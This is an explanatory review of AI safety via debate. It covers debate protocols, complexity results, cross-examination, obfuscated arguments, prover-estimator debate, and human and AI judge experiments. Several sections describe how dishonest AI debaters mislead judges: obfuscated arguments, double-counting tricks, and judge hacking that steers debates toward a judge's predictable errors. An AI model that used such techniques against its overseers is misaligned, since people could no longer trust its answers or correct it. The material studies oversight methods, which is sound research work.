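Irving and colleagues propose recursion, which means splitting a question into smaller questions of the same kind. Suppose a drone has photographed a dam in 1,024 sections, and the council wants to know how many are cracked. Any councillor can see whether one photograph shows a crack, but nobody has time to look at all 1,024. Two AI systems have examined every photograph. The defender claims that 30 sections are cracked, and the critic correctly claims that 36 are.

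1. The defender has to say how many of its 30 cracks are in the left half of the dam and how many are in the right half. It says 14 and 16, and the council checks that these add up to 30.
2. The total is wrong, so at least one of these two numbers is wrong too. The critic points to a half whose number is wrong.
3. The defender splits that half in the same way, and the critic again points to a part whose number is wrong.
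4. After ten choices by the critic, only one photograph is left. The defender says it shows no crack and the critic says it does, so the council looks at it.

If the defender had given the true total, it could have given the true number at every split, and the critic's choices would have led to a photograph that the defender had described correctly. So if both sides play well, the council gets the right answer by doing ten additions and looking at one photograph. In computer science terms, the photographs are the leaves of a tree. Each further choice doubles the number of leaves a debate can cover, so 20 choices are enough for more than a million.

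The council would learn very little about the total from a photograph chosen at random, but it learns a lot from this one because the critic wanted to win and chose the path that would do the defender the most damage. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur can't tell whether a professional's opening move was good but can count the score at the end. If both players are strong, the score is evidence about the moves that led to it.

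The method works only if the council judges the last photograph correctly and neither debater can fake it. Irving and colleagues note that a debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if the judge never sees the coin. The critic must also know which half contains the error, and the council must know how the answers to the smaller questions combine. Counts can be added, but the council has no such rule for combining steady gauges, an old crack and a doubtful spillway into a verdict on safety. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could state how confident they are in each piece of evidence, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the debater has overstated it. They say experiments are needed to find out whether people can judge such debates.

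### What the complexity result assumes

Irving and colleagues also describe the power of debate mathematically, using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that outputs "true" or "false" and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Polynomial time is a rough stand-in for what a computer can do in practice. They put no limit on the debaters' computing power.

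| Who speaks | What decides the answer | Problems this can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The judge's own calculation | P: problems with answers that are easy to compute |
| One system | Whether the system can find evidence that the judge accepts | NP: problems with solutions that are easy to check |
| Two systems, one turn each | Whether the first system can find evidence that the judge accepts whatever the second replies | Σ₂P: one level above NP |
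| Two systems, many turns | Whether the first system can win whatever the second does | PSPACE: problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take |

"AI Safety via Debate" proves that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, with a polynomial number of turns, gives the right answer. PSPACE includes counting the prime numbers with up to a given number of digits and finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. Complexity theorists generally believe, but haven't proved, that PSPACE contains far more problems than NP.

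The theorem assumes that the judge can be chosen to suit the problem, and that this judge is an algorithm that never makes a mistake in applying its test. A town can't choose its council that way. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They do infer that above some threshold of judging ability, the limit is set by the debaters' abilities rather than the judge's. They leave open whether people are above that threshold.

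People may be able to judge more than expected, because they can sometimes check a step without understanding it. In one of the paper's examples, two systems debate a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. They narrow their dispute to whether the "free functor" is unique. Both accept that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that, if these claims are true, the free functor is unique.

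The judge can't tell whether the three premises are true and must rely on the debaters to dispute any false ones. This is risky if the debaters are copies of one system, because they may share a false belief. The researchers expect the example to make readers uneasy, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical.

### Holding debaters to their earlier answers

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI tested versions of the debate game with people as debaters and judges. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) describe the aim in *Writeup* as finding ways for non-experts to get correct and helpful answers from experts. The debates were about physics puzzles that have clear answers but confuse most people.

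Unstructured debates went badly, even with intelligent and motivated judges. The dishonest debater avoided awkward questions by calling them ambiguous or changing the subject. A dishonest debater who spoke first could also frame the puzzle misleadingly, then support that framing with statements that were individually true. The team responded with a stricter format in which both sides state their claims at the same time, break them into smaller claims, and then focus on one disputed part.

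Splitting a claim into parts created a new way to cheat. There are four primes below 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7). Suppose the dishonest debater says there are five, with three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent challenges the first count, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5; if the second, 5 and 7. Either defence sounds fine by itself because "between" can include the endpoints, but together they count 5 twice. The debate follows only one of the two parts, so the judge never sees both defences.

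The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater can query a copy of its opponent saved earlier in the debate. A witness in court usually knows which answer would help, but the copy has no information about which part is now disputed, so it has no basis for choosing the more helpful meaning of "between". If its answer places 5 in the lower range only, the opponent can no longer use 5 to defend the upper range.

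Cross-examination lets a debater get the opponent to accept premises, which Oppy's conception of argument requires. In theory, it also extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to the even larger NEXP, though this result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. An earlier, small image experiment by Irving and colleagues also suggested that commitment matters, since making the liar name its false answer in advance raised the honest side's win rate from 74% to 89%.

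The judge still has to recognize that two answers conflict. This is easy when a debater puts the number 5 in two places, but harder with technical statements such as the engineer's two seepage figures. Honest debaters may also answer an obscure question inconsistently, so the judge has to decide which inconsistencies matter.

Even a real contradiction is only limited evidence about which answer is right, but verdicts in AI debate also shape how the systems later behave. Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to punish a debater for misleading behaviour that its opponent has exposed, even if this leaves the original question unanswered. Discouraging bad behaviour can conflict with choosing the right answer, because punishing a careless debater may mean rewarding a careful one whose answer is wrong.

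### Checking consistency without a debate

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), look for contradictions without an opponent. They ask an AI system several related questions and test whether its answers obey a rule that people understand. They found that a chess engine gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions, and that GPT-4 forecast sports records that would get worse as well as better over time, although a record can only improve. In a test about legal decisions, a system granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a crime to his record.

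Suppose an AI system tells the council that the dam has a 12% chance of overflowing before 2030 and an 8% chance of overflowing before 2035. At least one of these forecasts is wrong, because any overflow before 2030 is also an overflow before 2035. The council can see this without knowing the right figure or anything about dams.

Consistency checks require less of a judge than debate does, because the judge only needs to know the rule and be sure that it applies to the questions. But the checks don't show which answer is wrong, and they work only where somebody can state such a rule. A system that estimates 8% and 12% passes this check even if the true chances are 40% and 60%. Training a system to pass the checks might also make it consistent without making it more accurate. The checks are better for catching an unreliable adviser than for choosing between two careful ones.

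### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the debate about cracks, the critic could always identify which half contained an error. Suppose instead that the defender gives an argument of 1,000 steps for the dam's safety. The critic has good evidence that the conclusion is false, and therefore that some step is flawed, but neither system can identify which one. This is called an obfuscated argument. If only one step is flawed, a critic that challenges a step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it.

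Sampling more steps helps only a little. If the council checks 50 different steps, it will still miss the flaw 95% of the time. An argument with no flaws always passes this check, so the likelihood ratio for a pass is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, which means that passing is almost no evidence that the argument has no flaws.

For example, mathematicians know that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is the product of smaller primes, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater can argue that it is prime by picking some number X and making two claims, that RSA-2048 has no smaller prime factor up to X and that it has none above X. At least one claim must be false, but if the debater chooses X well, the honest debater can't say which without learning something about factors that nobody knows how to find.

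Debaters also ran into this problem with the physics puzzles. As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest expert could construct an obfuscated argument for every puzzle they studied. The dishonest expert splits the false claim into parts so that it isn't obvious which part is wrong, then does the same with the parts. The honest expert can often say only that there must be a mistake somewhere.

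No simple rule solves the problem. If the judge accepts every long argument in which the critic can't identify a flaw, obfuscated arguments win. If the judge rejects every long argument that the critic says must contain a flaw, a dishonest critic can defeat any long argument, even a correct one. Whether the argument is flawed or correct, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't, and nearly every step the judge checks turns out to be fine.

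The honest debater could try to start a second debate about whether the argument is of a suspicious kind, and this would sometimes work. For example, an argument that depends on knowing the factors of RSA-2048 should make people suspicious, because finding them is famously difficult. But an expert's suspicion may come from having solved hundreds of similar problems and sensing that this approach is needlessly messy. That is a good reason for the expert to doubt the argument, but it is very hard to convey to a judge who hasn't solved any such problems.

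A random check works much better if a few mistakes aren't enough to make the conclusion false. Suppose an argument's conclusion is false only if at least 100 of its 1,000 steps are wrong. If the conclusion were false, checking 50 random steps would expose at least one error more than 99% of the time.

### When the debaters have limited computing power

The original theorem avoids obfuscated arguments by assuming that the debaters can work out anything, including where a flaw is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras drop this assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). "Doubly" refers to the honest debater and the judge, who must both be able to do their parts with limited computing.

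The guarantee concerns the debaters' expected payoffs. The first debater's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts the claim, and the second's is the probability that the judge rejects it. If the protocol ensures that an honest debater can always secure a two-thirds chance of winning, the first debater can expect at least 2/3 when the claim is true, and the second can expect at least 2/3 when it is false, whatever the opponent does. An honest debater with limited computing power therefore does better than a dishonest one, even if the dishonest one has exponentially more.

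There must be a procedure for answering the question that is short enough for the honest debater to complete. Suppose an inspection manual lists a million simple checks, each of which uses the results of earlier ones. The council could do any one check but not all of them, while the honest debater can do them all and so knows every correct result. If the dishonest debater reports a different final result, the honest one can find where their calculations first differ by repeatedly halving the procedure, which takes about 20 rounds. The council then does that one check.

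The protocols also cover some procedures that involve chance, which Irving and colleagues had left as an open problem. For example, if two systems are simulating 100 days of weather, and each day has a 10% chance of heavy rain, a dishonest debater could report heavy rain every day. The chance of 100 such days in a row is practically zero, but a judge who looked at only one day would miss the deception because no single day would look suspicious. The newer guarantee applies if small changes to the probabilities at each step change the final answer only slightly.

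Requiring the honest debater to carry out the whole procedure excludes some of the questions people most want help with. An AI system may have learned to recognize dangerous dams from thousands of examples, much as an experienced engineer learns to read gauges. Its judgement may be excellent even if nobody can turn it into a series of simple checks that the system could complete.

### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

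Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (2025), address obfuscated arguments directly by giving the debaters different jobs:

1. The prover makes a claim and splits it into smaller claims that are supposed to support it.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover chooses one of these claims and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
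4. The two repeat the process with that claim, until they reach one that the judge can decide.

The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, so it doesn't have to find a flaw. In the argument with 1,000 steps and one hidden flaw, it can give each step a probability of 99.9%. If the conclusion needs every step and the steps are independent, the probability that all are correct is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. To do better, the prover would have to show which estimates are wrong, but it doesn't know where the flaw is either. It could truthfully say of almost any step that 99.9% is slightly too low, but raising one estimate to 100% hardly changes the result.

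But the estimator can do the same to an honest argument of 1,000 correct steps, lowering the probability of its conclusion to 37%. The guarantee therefore requires stability, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not change the verdict on the main one. Under that condition, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent.

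An argument is stable in this sense if it has slack. Suppose the case for the dam needs at least 600 of its 1,000 gauges to be normal, and 900 are. If the estimator gives each of these 900 a 99.9% probability of being normal instead of 100%, the expected number falls by less than one, and the conclusion stands. A long mathematical proof has no such slack, since a single wrong line can ruin it.

The protocol therefore makes false conclusions less likely to win, but some true conclusions will also lose if the only arguments for them are long and fragile. How much this matters depends on how often important truths have stable arguments and whether AI systems can learn to find them, neither of which is settled by the mathematics.

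### Mistakes that a debater can aim for

All these guarantees assume that the judge answers the last, small question correctly, or at least does so often enough. This may be difficult even when the question is about a single photograph, because the debaters help decide which photograph the judge sees.

Suppose the council would judge 1,023 of the 1,024 photographs correctly but get the remaining one wrong, because the shadow of a cable looks exactly like a crack. It would be right about a randomly chosen photograph 99.9% of the time. This time the defender has given the correct total, and the critic is lying. If the critic can predict the council's mistake, it makes the ten choices that lead to that photograph. The critic then wins with a false claim because the council mistakes the shadow for a crack.

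A lying defender can do something similar by choosing where to put the error in its count. It gives correct numbers everywhere except on the path to a real crack that the council will overlook. The honest critic would lose by challenging a correct number, so it has to follow the error and lead the council to the photograph that the council will misjudge.

Judge hacking means winning a debate by exploiting the judge's predictable errors instead of by being right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a theoretical paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), which shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues consider a judge's worst-case performance across all the claims a debater could steer towards to be crucial.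 A judge's average accuracy is a poor measure of that performance.

People make predictable errors. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* cites evidence that even trained judges are prone to anchoring (staying too close to the first number they hear), hindsight bias and mistakes in statistical reasoning. Irving and colleagues worried most about belief bias, which is accepting an argument because one already believes its conclusion. The honest debater can warn the judge about a bias, which helps if biases are easier to reduce than to exploit.

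### Would a jury help?

Voudouris and colleagues suggest that a diverse jury could reduce the risk, because a trick would then have to work on most of the jurors. Irving and colleagues had also proposed taking a majority vote. Suppose each juror misjudges 10% of the 1,024 photographs and the jurors' errors are independent:

| Number of jurors | Photographs that a majority would misjudge, on average |
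|---|---|
| 1 | 102 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 7 | 3 |
| 11 | 0.3 |

A jury of three is much more accurate than one juror, but about 29 photographs would still mislead it, and a dishonest debater needs only one. With eleven jurors, there will usually be no such photograph.

These figures depend heavily on the jurors making different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate in juries of AI judges, on a scale from 0 (errors are independent) to 1 (jurors always err together). On one benchmark, juries of identical models from the Qwen3 family scored between 0.94 and 0.97, and juries of MiniMax models between 0.66 and 0.71. Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent either.

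With a correlation of 0.7, under the kind of statistical model that paper uses, three jurors would misjudge about 99 of the photographs instead of 29, so the extra jurors would barely help. People with different backgrounds may do better than copies of one AI model, but they can share errors too. For example, nearly everyone will mistake a shadow that looks exactly like a crack for a real one.

Carro and colleagues list four questions that Voudouris and colleagues leave open: how to use jurors' confidence, how diverse a jury should be, whether jurors should discuss the case, and whether juries should combine people with AI systems. Discussion could let the one juror who recognizes the shadow inform the others. But it could also make jurors' errors more alike, which would remove much of the benefit of having a jury.

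### How much must the judge read?

Adding jurors multiplies the human effort needed to judge a debate, so it matters how much of the debate each juror has to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues study this in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) using debate query complexity, the number of bits of a debate the judge has to look at to decide who won.

A simple case shows why the judge can need to read only a few bits. Suppose a calculation consists of 1,024 operations, each of which combines two bits into one. The defender writes down the result of every operation, and the critic gives the number of one it says is wrong. The judge reads that number, which takes ten bits, then checks the operation by reading its two inputs and its output, for a total of 13 bits. With a million operations, the judge would read about 23 bits.

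Reading only 13 bits protects the judge from careless mistakes. A judge who misreads 1% of bits at random has about a 12% chance of making at least one mistake in 13 bits, but would almost certainly make several when reading all 1,024 results. Reading less doesn't protect against judge hacking, because a dishonest critic would choose the one operation that the judge misunderstands.

### What a safety case would have to show

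A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving (2025) sketched one for an AI system trained through debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, summarize it as depending on debate to supply a reward that developers can trust, along with further assumptions about training and obfuscated arguments. The developer would have to defend four claims:

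- The system has become good at the debate game.
- Being good at the game means that the system is mostly honest.
- The system won't become much less honest after people start using it.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

The second claim depends most on the judge. It requires a protocol that obfuscated arguments can't defeat, for which Buhl and colleagues rely on prover-estimator debate and its stability condition. It also requires human judges to reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions they will actually judge.

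To find out whether human judges are reliable, a developer has to measure their accuracy on the questions that well-trained debaters choose, ideally including some debaters whose only goal is to get a false answer past the judge. Debaters that have trained for a long time will have learned which questions people get wrong, and they will steer debates towards those. People could therefore answer 99% of thousands of typical questions correctly and still be unreliable judges of these debates.

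The fourth claim allows for the mistakes that remain. If a system suggests thousands of experiments and researchers can check the results, a few dishonest answers may only waste some time. The council can't rely on that allowance, because one wrong answer about the dam could flood the town.

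## What have experiments with less expert judges found?

Most experiments on AI debate use questions whose answers the researchers know and the judge doesn't. The judge chooses an answer after hearing AI systems argue, and the researchers count how often the choice is right. If each debate has one right and one wrong answer, and the judge picks the right one 70% of the time, wrong answers win the other 30%. A right answer is then about 2.3 times as likely to win as a wrong one, which is a likelihood ratio of 70/30. A judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time, which gives a ratio of 1.

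### What is the right comparison?

An accuracy of 70% after a debate doesn't show that the debate helped if the judge would have scored 70% without it. Researchers therefore record what judges think beforehand, or ask similar judges to answer unaided. But judges might learn from any conversation with a well-informed AI system, so researchers also want to know what the second debater adds.

In consultancy, a single AI adviser argues for one answer with no opposing debater, usually while the judge asks it questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate. In the standard version, the experimenters make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy stands in for a bad case of training from human feedback, in which a system learns to convince people whether or not it is right.

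Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that debate can beat this version of consultancy too easily, because a debate always includes the case for the right answer and half of the consultancy sessions leave it out. They also think accuracy is the wrong measure, because a judge who believes whatever answer an AI system chooses to defend can be accurate without supervising anything. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time, so such a judge would also be more than 90% accurate.

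They propose comparing the judge's confidence in the true answer when a system argues for it with the judge's confidence in the false answer when a system argues for that. If these are 80% and 60%, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. This is the logarithm of 0.8/0.6, a kind of likelihood ratio in which the judge's confidence replaces the pass rate. The judge who believes everything scores 0 because the two confidences are equal.

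Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Debate scored highest, and consultancy scored lower than letting the judge decide alone. A single argument with no conversation also scored higher than consultancy, which suggests that talking to the adviser made this judge easier to manipulate. The experiment used one judge model and 100 easy problems, so it mainly demonstrates how the measure works.

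Open consultancy is a fairer comparison because the adviser chooses which answer to defend and isn't forced to argue for one it would reject. But today's systems usually choose the right answer, so it is a weak test of how judges would cope with an adviser that tried to mislead them.

### Debates about a text the judge can't see

The early experiments mostly used reading comprehension. The debaters could see a long passage and the judge couldn't, which made the judge less informed but not necessarily less able. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one or two rounds of argument between people didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did.

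In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger AI models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. In consultancy, stronger advisers made judges less accurate because the judges agreed with them more often, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues summarize the result in *Confirmation bias* (2025).

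*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge can see everything the debaters see. Debate still tended to beat consultancy, but by a smaller margin, and it didn't consistently beat a judge who answered directly.

Elasky and colleagues infer from this history that some of the early gains came from debaters finding evidence in the passage, not from judges getting better at checking arguments. The hidden-text results support debate as a way to settle disputes about what a document says. In the dam hearing, engineers who disagree about what an inspection log records can point the council to the right page, and the council can read it. But the council could have every page and still not know which engineer is right about what the readings imply.

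### Can debate correct people's mistakes?

Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgments from people across five experiments. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, with ten questions on each. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each debater made three statements of up to 100 words.

The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the participants started with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s only supported exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market. Participants chose between two statements like these, one true and one false, then read a debate and chose again.

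| What participants did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate, then answered the same question | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Talked to one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |

Only the first row shows a statistically significant change (p = 0.028, after correction for the number of tests). Its percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 answers being right before the debates and 53 afterwards. Debate clearly changed more answers for the better than for the worse, but the final accuracy is unimpressive because 92 people tossing coins would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. A win has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, so a council that started at 50% should end at about 58%.

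The comparison with consultancy is also weaker than it looks. The two groups started 10 points apart, and a significant change in only one of them doesn't establish that they changed by different amounts. After their sessions, the groups were about 9 points apart, a gap that could easily arise by chance in samples of this size.

The third row shows whether people learned something general. If a debate about American policy persuades someone that supersonic airliners existed, they should do better on a question about a later accident. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers, because accuracy after the debate was nearly the same as in the first row. But the corrected test against guessing gave p = 1.0, so it provides no evidence of transfer. The difference between the two debate groups could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points one way to 13 points the other, a range too wide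 to establish that they performed equally well.

Judges were right more often when they were confident. In the pooled data from the first debate experiment and a group experiment, 61.3% of all answers after a debate were right, compared with 74% of answers given with at least 75% confidence. A supervisor could therefore act on the confident answers and investigate the rest, although only about a quarter of answers met a threshold of 85%.

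### Judges who already have strong opinions

The participants in that experiment had beliefs about unfamiliar topics that they may not have cared about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people had already taken sides. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about it and 34 sceptics to judge 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o debated or advised for three rounds, citing sources, and the judges could ask questions. There were 448 sessions of debate and 448 of advice.

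| Judges | Debate: before and after | Consultancy: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Its advantage over consultancy was large for mainstream judges, mainly because consultancy made them less accurate. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debate sessions. For sceptics, debate's advantage over consultancy was only 4.7 points. The paper reports two p-values for that difference, 0.2 in the text and below 0.01 in a figure caption, and 0.2 fits the sample size much better.

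The adviser argued for the wrong answer in about half of the consultancy sessions, so these figures are open to the objection that the comparison is too easy. But Rahman and colleagues also break down the consultancy results according to whether the adviser was right. This makes it possible to work out how well the judges told good advice from bad:

| | Judges sided with the right answer's advocate | Judges sided with the wrong answer's advocate | Likelihood ratio |
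|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 84% | 63% | 1.3 |
| Debate | 70% | 30% | 2.3 |

Debate also did better than a lone adviser in this fairer comparison. Judges believed a lone adviser most of the time, whether it was right or wrong, so persuading them was weak evidence that it was right. An adviser arguing for the wrong answer persuaded judges less than half as often when it faced an opponent.

Accuracy can mislead because, under consultancy, it depends on how often the adviser is right. On the same figures, if the adviser had been right 90% of the time and judges had reacted in the same way, their accuracy under consultancy would have been about 79%, well above the 70% for debate. The two methods would have been equally accurate with an adviser that was right about 70% of the time. Consultancy may therefore be better for someone who only wants answers from a system that is usually honest,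 but anyone trying to find out whether the system is being honest should prefer debate.

Judges were overconfident under both methods. The Brier score measures the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after talking to a single adviser (consultancy), which is worse than if they had always said 50%.

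These results concern claims with published evidence that the debaters could cite. They don't establish that debate would work as well on a controversy where experts disagree. Each of the 68 judges also took part in many sessions, so the 896 sessions provide less independent information than they would if each had a different judge.

### When the AI system is usually right

In real use, judges will often know the AI system's answer and expect it to be right. Recchia and colleagues studied how this expectation affects judgment. They told participants that a version of GPT-4 was usually but not always right, then let them discuss difficult questions with it. For the first study, they recruited 192 people and used questions on which the model was 75% accurate. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

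Reading both arguments gave no overall advantage, though it helped when the model was wrong. In a second study, people researched the model's long answers online. One group also received research guidance from the same model, but this gave them no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

A person who always agrees with a model that is 75% accurate will also be 75% accurate, without judging anything. A second judge who accepts 80% of the model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones is also 75% accurate (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6), but only this judge's approval is evidence that an answer is right. Readers can't see this difference if an experiment reports only accuracy.

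Recchia and colleagues found signs of this problem in data from Bowman and colleagues, who had reported in 2022 that people working with a chat model beat both unaided people and the model alone, and suggested that careful questioning had helped. But on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were *less* likely to answer correctly. A simpler explanation for the advantage is that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others. This works only while people know things that the model doesn't, so the advantage will shrink as models improve.

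Neither study tested a full debate. Participants in the first saw two opposing arguments and then had an open conversation with a model, but no second system responded to what the model said in that conversation. The results are mainly a reason for caution about judges who know which answer the system favours. In a debate between equally capable systems, the judge has less reason to defer to either.

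### AI judges

Training an AI system takes far more verdicts than people can supply, so a developer would probably use a weaker AI model as the judge. Carro and colleagues gave their questions to several models:

| AI judge | Right before | Right after a debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
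| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these judges could already answer the questions, probably because the answers were in their training data, so they don't count as non-experts here. Debate could hardly improve Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy, but it could expose a judge to persuasive arguments for false claims. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model in the table, fell by about 25 percentage points to slightly below 50%.

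To make the test more like the human one, the researchers also instructed the models to hold a true or a false general belief about each topic. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly kept its assigned belief. Its accuracy after a debate rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with true beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with false ones. Other models did better, and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% overall. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from an assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its assigned belief might only have been following the first instruction.

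Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is neither too close to the debaters in ability nor too far behind them. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2024. But the human results don't fit this suggestion well, since debate helped the participants even though the gap between them and Claude Opus 4.5 was presumably the largest of all. Lacking information may affect a judge differently from having low ability. A person who has never read about supersonic airliners can still notice that one side has avoided a question, but a very small model may not.

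In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, AI judges given human-like personas reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without personas. Again, the judges may have already known some of the answers.

### When does a critic help?

Elasky and colleagues looked for a condition that would predict when an AI judge benefits from debate. In their version of debate, one system proposes a solution and argues for it, and a critic agrees or disagrees. Neither has to defend an answer it thinks is false. They compared this with open consultancy, which has the same proposer but no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, which a computer can check. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution.

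They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right solutions and identifying wrong ones. A judge that accepts everything therefore scores badly even if most solutions are right. The table shows the change from consultancy to debate, in percentage points:

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
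| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row was 7.3 points.

In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objection as if it were testimony. Adding the critic made the judge in these two pairings check less.

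The improvement came largely from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. That rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the rate at which they rejected right ones stayed about the same. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones. If it starts accepting only 30% of wrong ones, the likelihood ratio of an acceptance rises from 2 to about 2.7. The critic made these judges better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, whereas the opposing experts in Levett and Kovera's mock trial only made jurors more sceptical.

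A critic can give the judge something easy to check, such as an input on which a program fails, and the judge can work through that one case. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and rebuttals made no measurable difference. For these tasks, a single independent critique would be about as useful as a full debate and take less work.

Five pairings aren't enough to establish a general rule, and the two that failed also involved less capable models. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) adds mathematics problems and describes the condition instead as a minimum level of ability in the judge. More pairings, such as an able judge with a critic no better than the judge, could separate the explanations.

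The developer still needs a judge even if the critic is better at spotting errors, because the developer may not trust the critic. The experiment didn't test that situation, since nobody had given its critics a reason to mislead. It measured whether judges can use help from an honest critic.

### Do panels of judges do better?

Carro and colleagues tested several ways of combining judges. The best result with people came from voting after a debate, with each vote weighted by the voter's confidence; group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Ordinary majority voting did nearly as well, rising from 43.1% to 62.5%. The researchers calculated both results from answers they had already collected for other experiments, so they still need to confirm them with new groups.

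The size of the improvement is plausible, because three independent jurors who are each right 61% of the time reach the right majority verdict about 66% of the time. A weighted vote that is right 65.3% of the time has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, compared with 1.4 for the single judges in the first debate experiment.

Discussion did not significantly improve accuracy. In groups of two to four people, accuracy was 63.0% after reading the debate and 62.2% after talking about it. The groups that solved the Wason task improved a lot through discussion, but there one member could demonstrate the answer to the others, whereas nobody in these groups could demonstrate what American aviation policy had been. People who discussed the question with two AI models went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which wasn't a significant improvement either.

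Discussion could make judges less accurate when they were copies of one AI model. The accuracy of three-judge panels that had to reach a consensus fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. When one judge disagreed with the other two, the outcome depended more on which side had the majority than on which side was right. Dissenting judges who had the correct answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while those who had a wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time.

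Panels that mixed different models did better. With seven judges, discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and lone or outnumbered judges were more likely to correct an error than to abandon a right answer. These panels also had more varied personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. Increasing panel size from three to seven made no significant difference, as one would expect if the judges make the same mistakes.

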